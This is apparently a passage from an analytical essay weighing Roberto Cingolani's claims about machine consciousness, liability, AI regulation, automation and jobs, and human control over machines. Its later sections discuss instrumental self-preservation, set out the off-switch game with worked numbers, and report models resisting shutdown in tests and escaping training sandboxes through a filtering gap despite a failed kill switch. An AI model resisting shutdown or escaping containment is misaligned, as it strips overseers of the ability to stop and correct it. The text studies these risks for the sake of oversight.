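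The philosopher David Chalmers supports the functionalist side with a thought experiment. Surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that send exactly the same signals. The person's behaviour can't change, so if the feelings faded along the way, the person would go on sincerely describing vivid pain while having less and less of it. Chalmers finds that hard to believe. Seth's side can reply that such a chip may be impossible, since a neuron also responds to hormones, uses nutrients and clears waste, and a part that did all this would be close to a living cell. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) frames the disagreement in terms of levels, with the verdict on a machine depending on how detailed a description of the brain's workings one considers critical. Functionalism and the biological view begin to converge when that description is detailed enough.

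Few specialists are certain whether machines can be conscious. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), Chalmers thought it reasonable to give at least a one-in-three chance that consciousness requires biology. He also cited a survey of philosophers in which about 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that future AI systems will be conscious, and 27% rejected it or leaned against it.

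### Putting a number on it

Researchers have tried to assess whether particular systems are conscious without first settling this dispute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an influential 2023 report that took functionalism as a working hypothesis, because that made the question testable, and drew a list of indicators from scientific theories of consciousness. In one of these theories, a workspace of limited capacity in the brain broadcasts its contents to many specialised processes, so an assessor looks for a similar bottleneck in the machine. The report found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time, and no obvious technical barrier to building one. Later work suggests that language models have something like this bottleneck.

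In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) combined 13 stances on what consciousness requires instead of choosing one theory. Their model uses more than 200 indicators. It starts from a probability of one in six that a system is conscious and updates this on the evidence under each stance. For the language models of 2024, the median probability ranged from 0.02 under the stance based on similarity to living things to 0.57 under the one based on complex cognition.

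Bayes' rule shows how far apart these are:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | conscious) ÷ P(evidence | not conscious)

A one-in-six probability of consciousness is odds of 1 to 5, or 0.2. On the biological stance, the evidence divided those odds by roughly ten, to about 0.0204, which is a probability of 0.02. On the cognitive stance, it multiplied them by between six and seven, to about 1.33, which is a probability of 0.57. Shiller and colleagues concluded that the evidence as a whole was against consciousness in these models, but not decisively, and much less strongly than for simpler AI. Their results don't cover the far more capable models of 2026.

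Indicators designed for people may also mislead when applied to machines. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) examines a test for two distinct states in a brain's responses. When the human version was applied unchanged to simulated data in which the responses varied smoothly, it reported two states 651 times in 1,000 at one setting.

None of this supports the word "never". To justify it for feeling, Cingolani needed to show that only biochemistry can produce feeling, but in the AgenSIR interview he asserted this without an argument. Seth offers reasons for it, but they fall well short of proof. Cingolani also needed to show that no machine will ever have the right biochemistry, and he said in the Regione Lombardia interview that he wanted to bring biochemistry into robotics, which counts against this. In 2022 the Australian company Cortical Labs and its collaborators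 reported that living neurons on a chip had learned to play a simple version of Pong. Cingolani could reply that a robot with a nervous system of living cells would no longer be a machine, but then "never" would follow from his definition of "machine" and would not limit what engineers can build.

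## Responsibility, jobs and control over machines

The sixth question in Cingolani's book is about ethical responsibility, and in interviews he placed that responsibility on people. While he was at IIT, he told AgenSIR that all technology is neutral in itself but can do harm "in the hands of a fool". He wanted scientists, politicians and entrepreneurs to write an ethical and legal framework with moral philosophers, theologians and educators. He also wanted technology to keep advancing in the meantime, faster if possible.

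He took a similar position at a 2017 conference on humans and humanoids at the Vatican's Pontifical Council for Culture. According to LabParlamento, he suggested that a legal code could govern dealings between people and robots. The European Parliament had just adopted a resolution that raised the possibility of making the most autonomous robots "electronic persons", liable for damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected to this idea in an open letter the next year, partly because manufacturers might escape liability.

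Under article 2052 of the Italian civil code, whoever owns or uses an animal is liable for the harm it does, even if it has escaped, unless they can prove that a chance event was the cause. Courts don't have to decide whether the animal is guilty. Putting the whole burden on the owner makes less sense for a robot, because its maker can change its behaviour overnight with a software update. The European Union's 2024 directive on product liability accordingly treats software, including AI, as a product whose maker is liable for defects.

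### Making technology neutral

By 2024 Cingolani's view of neutrality had shifted. When the interviewer from Civiltà delle Macchine asked whether technology was perhaps not so neutral, he replied that people must always work to make it neutral. He had just given the example of the car. Draught animals had covered the streets of nineteenth-century New York in dung, and the car solved that problem, then became the source of what he put at a third of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. (This is too high, since all transport together produces about a quarter of the carbon dioxide from energy use.)

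His earlier remark about fools doesn't fit the car well, because most of the drivers responsible were sensible people on their way to work. AI can also do harm when no fool is using it. In the 2010s Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting program after its engineers found that it marked down women's applications. They had trained it on ten years of CVs, mostly from men, and nobody had programmed it to discriminate. If making a system neutral takes work, the people who build it are responsible for more than keeping it from people who would misuse it.

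The philosopher Chiara Cappelletto goes further in the same issue. She thinks it naive to call digital technology good or bad depending on its use, because tools also change how their users think, feel and act. She also says that users cannot see how a program gets from an input to an output, so they give up control over their own actions to engineers, whether they like it or not. This second point damages Cingolani's argument more, because people can reasonably be held responsible for how they use a tool only if they have some idea what it will do.

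Patrick Bezombes, who chaired France's committee on AI standards, gives a practical reason for involving philosophers. Confidentiality favors making data anonymous, but quality control and security require engineers to trace where data came from. Computer science alone cannot determine how much of one to give up for the other. The conflict is especially sharp for health data, which Cingolani wanted strictly protected.

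### A highway code without cars

The 2024 interview appeared just after the European Parliament approved the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence. The Act bans some uses, including social scoring and emotion recognition at school and at work, and sets requirements for systems such as ChatGPT. Cingolani compared it to a very detailed highway code in a place with no cars. He said Europe had lost out in 5G, had no cloud of its own and lagged in supercomputing, but produced "lots of very elegant regulations".

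But Europeans use plenty of AI, even if other countries built most of it, and they need protection from imported systems as much as from local ones. The jurist Andrea Simoncini, also writing in that issue, concedes that none of the world's ten leading AI companies was European, but points out that foreign companies must follow European rules to sell in Europe. The interviewer put a similar objection to Cingolani, who called it trite and did not answer it. His complaint is stronger as a point about industrial policy, since rules alone do not create companies. Bezombes, who defends regulation because products nobody trusts have no market, also thinks public money for European chips and computers is essential.

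The remark also fits poorly with what Cingolani had said seven years earlier, when he asked, in effect, for the highway code to be written before the cars arrived. He told Regione Lombardia in 2017 that society needed rules for automation and should discuss it before it happened, because people had realised too late how pervasive the internet was.

### Ten jobs for every one lost

In the Lombardy interview, Cingolani accepted that automation would take some jobs, mainly routine, low-skilled ones in rich countries. But he expected things to even out after a few years, with ten jobs appearing in other areas for every one lost. He named manufacturing, technical service and new occupations such as cloud manager. He worried that technology was now growing faster than society could absorb it, whereas until the 1970s people had had time to get used to it. He correctly predicted that there would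 be no massive loss of jobs within three years.

The ten-to-one ratio cannot hold for a large wave of automation. The United States has about 160 million jobs. If machines took 5% of them, or 8 million, the ratio would require 80 million new jobs, far more than the country has people to fill. The weaker claim that new kinds of work appear over time has good historical support. The economist David Autor and colleagues found that about 60% of American workers in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940. But that change took nearly eighty years, so it offers little help to someone who loses a job at fifty.

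In 2024 Cingolani said that AI would certainly affect employment in the medium term, though it would also create new jobs. Unlike his Italian, the magazine's English translation presents new jobs as the only effect. He added that, to protect work, he would worry more about wages and freedom in contracts than about AI.

Recent American figures do not look like ten for one. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the more than 1.5 million people whom American employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month. The economists also estimate that construction work linked to data centres has added 319,000 jobs above trend since 2022.

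The two figures measure different things, so subtracting one from the other does not show that AI added 111,000 jobs. The layoff count omits posts that companies left empty. Goldman's own model estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries in June, roughly twice the rate of announced layoffs. The construction figure is an estimate rather than a headcount, and the work ends when the building is finished.

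The layoff count is also weak evidence of what caused the layoffs. Executives choose which reason to announce, and AI may sound better to investors than falling sales. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 job cuts in May and only 1,265 in October, although AI models had not become less capable over the summer. A company may also cut staff to pay for AI that cannot yet do their work. Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks these announcements, said that the money for those roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the workers.

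AI may be having a larger effect on hiring. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. The researchers say employers never hired the missing workers. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average, while across the broader economy it had hardly changed.

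That difference between industries is suggestive, but the 1.5 million is the gap between actual employment and a projection of the earlier trend, so it includes the effects of everything else that has changed since. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. A better test would compare companies that adopted AI with similar ones that did not. Demand for office workers is also not simply collapsing. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that finance and professional services led a rise in vacancies in October, although the hiring rate held steady.

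Goldman's Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If they do so again, few layoffs before a recession would be weak evidence of how many will come during one. In November, Goldman expected companies to keep hiring and firing few workers for another year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*).

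Cingolani's warning about a difficult transition has held up better than his ratio. In *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) forecast that the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But they estimate that about 11 million workers (range 6 to 16 million) may have to change occupation, and that only one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. About 85% of the growing jobs require some kind of credential. These are forecasts, but they fit Cingolani's call for continuous education to prevent a split between first-class and second-class citizens.

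These figures count jobs, not pay, so they don't test his claim that wages and contracts matter more than AI. The claim also treats wages and contracts as more separate from AI than they are. Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on economic policy, argues that workers get better pay and conditions when employers compete for them. If AI weakens demand for labour, it also weakens wages, and laws that protect contracts do little for graduates who can't find work.

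### Fools, buttons and instincts

In the seventh chapter, Cingolani asks what people should be afraid of. His answer in the AgenSIR interview was "natural stupidity": anyone can stop a machine by pushing a button, he said, but it is much harder to stop the people in charge of nuclear weapons. In 2024 he added that machines have no self-preservation instinct and that humans project their own phobias onto them. He argued that even a machine that had learned everything humans know would have no interest in making decisions unless someone asked it to.

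The nuclear comparison weakens the case for the button. Not launching a missile is mechanically easy, and the danger comes from whoever has the authority to launch it. Similarly, a person using AI to do harm will not push the button. It therefore gives little protection against the fool Cingolani fears most, though it helps when a machine goes wrong and the people in charge want it to stop.

Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun shared his view of instinct. They argued in *Scientific American* in 2019 that animals want to survive because they evolved to, and that AI has no such history. This is a good reason not to expect a machine to fear death, but a system can have a reason to keep running without that fear.

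The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the classic version of this objection in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He imagined a robot whose only goal is to play chess well. It can't play if someone switches it off, so staying on becomes an instrumental goal, a means to playing chess, although nobody gave it a wish to survive. Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, made the same point in 2019 about a robot sent to get coffee, which can't fetch it "if you're dead".

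The argument applies only to a system that plans ahead, accounts for the possibility of being switched off, and has no stronger reason to allow it. An ordinary chess program evaluates only positions on the board, so it doesn't resist being closed. An agent working on a long task with access to the computer that runs it is a more plausible case. Cingolani's proviso that someone would have to ask offers little reassurance here, because people use agents by giving them tasks. Legge Zero's *Pillola rossa o pillola blu?* reports that some language models have resisted being switched off in tests.

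### When a machine should leave the switch alone

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues suggested, as a solution, that a machine should be uncertain about what people want. If a person reaches for the switch, the machine can then infer that it was probably about to do something bad.

In their game a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot is trying to benefit the human but does not know whether the action will. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth, on average,

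0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.

Switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and the human knows which case is the real one, the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Waiting is therefore worth 4 more than acting, and the robot has a reason of its own to leave the switch working. The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good:

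| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for the human | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

When the robot is certain, waiting gains nothing, so any small drawback, such as a delay, makes acting at once the better choice. This does no harm if the robot is right. But a robot that is certain when the true probability is 0.6 will act every time, and people will get an average of 2 when they could have had 6.

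Human error changes the sums as well. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whichever case is real. In the first example waiting is now worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.4 × *e* × (−10) = 6 − 10*e*,

which is better than acting only while *e* is below 0.4. For a robot that is 99% confident, the human's error rate must be below 1%. The robot should defer only to someone less likely to be wrong than it is. This is awkward for Cingolani, who trusted the button and also thought human stupidity the greater danger. The more foolish the person at the switch, the weaker the reason for such a machine to obey.

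The game also assumes that the machine's goal is to benefit the human. Omohundro's chess robot has no such goal, so being unsure what people want would give it no reason to wait. Developers would first have to build a machine that has this goal and stays suitably unsure what people want, and the calculation does not show how to do that.

### What stopping a model involves

Even a cooperative machine can be hard to stop safely. A wheeled robot beside a bed can stand still, but a heavy walking robot such as IIT's HyQ may fall on someone nearby if someone cuts its power. A driverless car on a motorway has to slow down and pull over before it shuts down. Safety standards for machinery therefore distinguish between cutting the power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop first.

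With a large language model, it is hard to know what to stop and to reach all of it. OpenAI had two scares in 2026. Heath (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company had paused training of its most advanced models after an unreleased one escaped its sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cited a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early signs that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's safety rules class as "critical".

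On 20 September another research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of internet addresses. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the company's kill switch failed. People still managed to stop the work, as Cingolani would have expected, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

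In November OpenAI set out its new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers for weaknesses. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Staff can also order a halt, and a central system then cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds. A model must be reviewed before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before its release to the public.

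Thirty-five seconds is quick for an organisation, but a model can do a lot in that time. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, one copy could write 3,500 tokens, enough for a fair-sized program, and a developer may be running thousands of copies. Halting a model also does not undo what it has already done, such as sending a message or copying a file to another machine.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI also proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good results. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The company admitted that matching those industries' rigour would be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

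All these measures depend on the developer controlling the computers that run the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine what it does), anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy that the developer cannot switch off.
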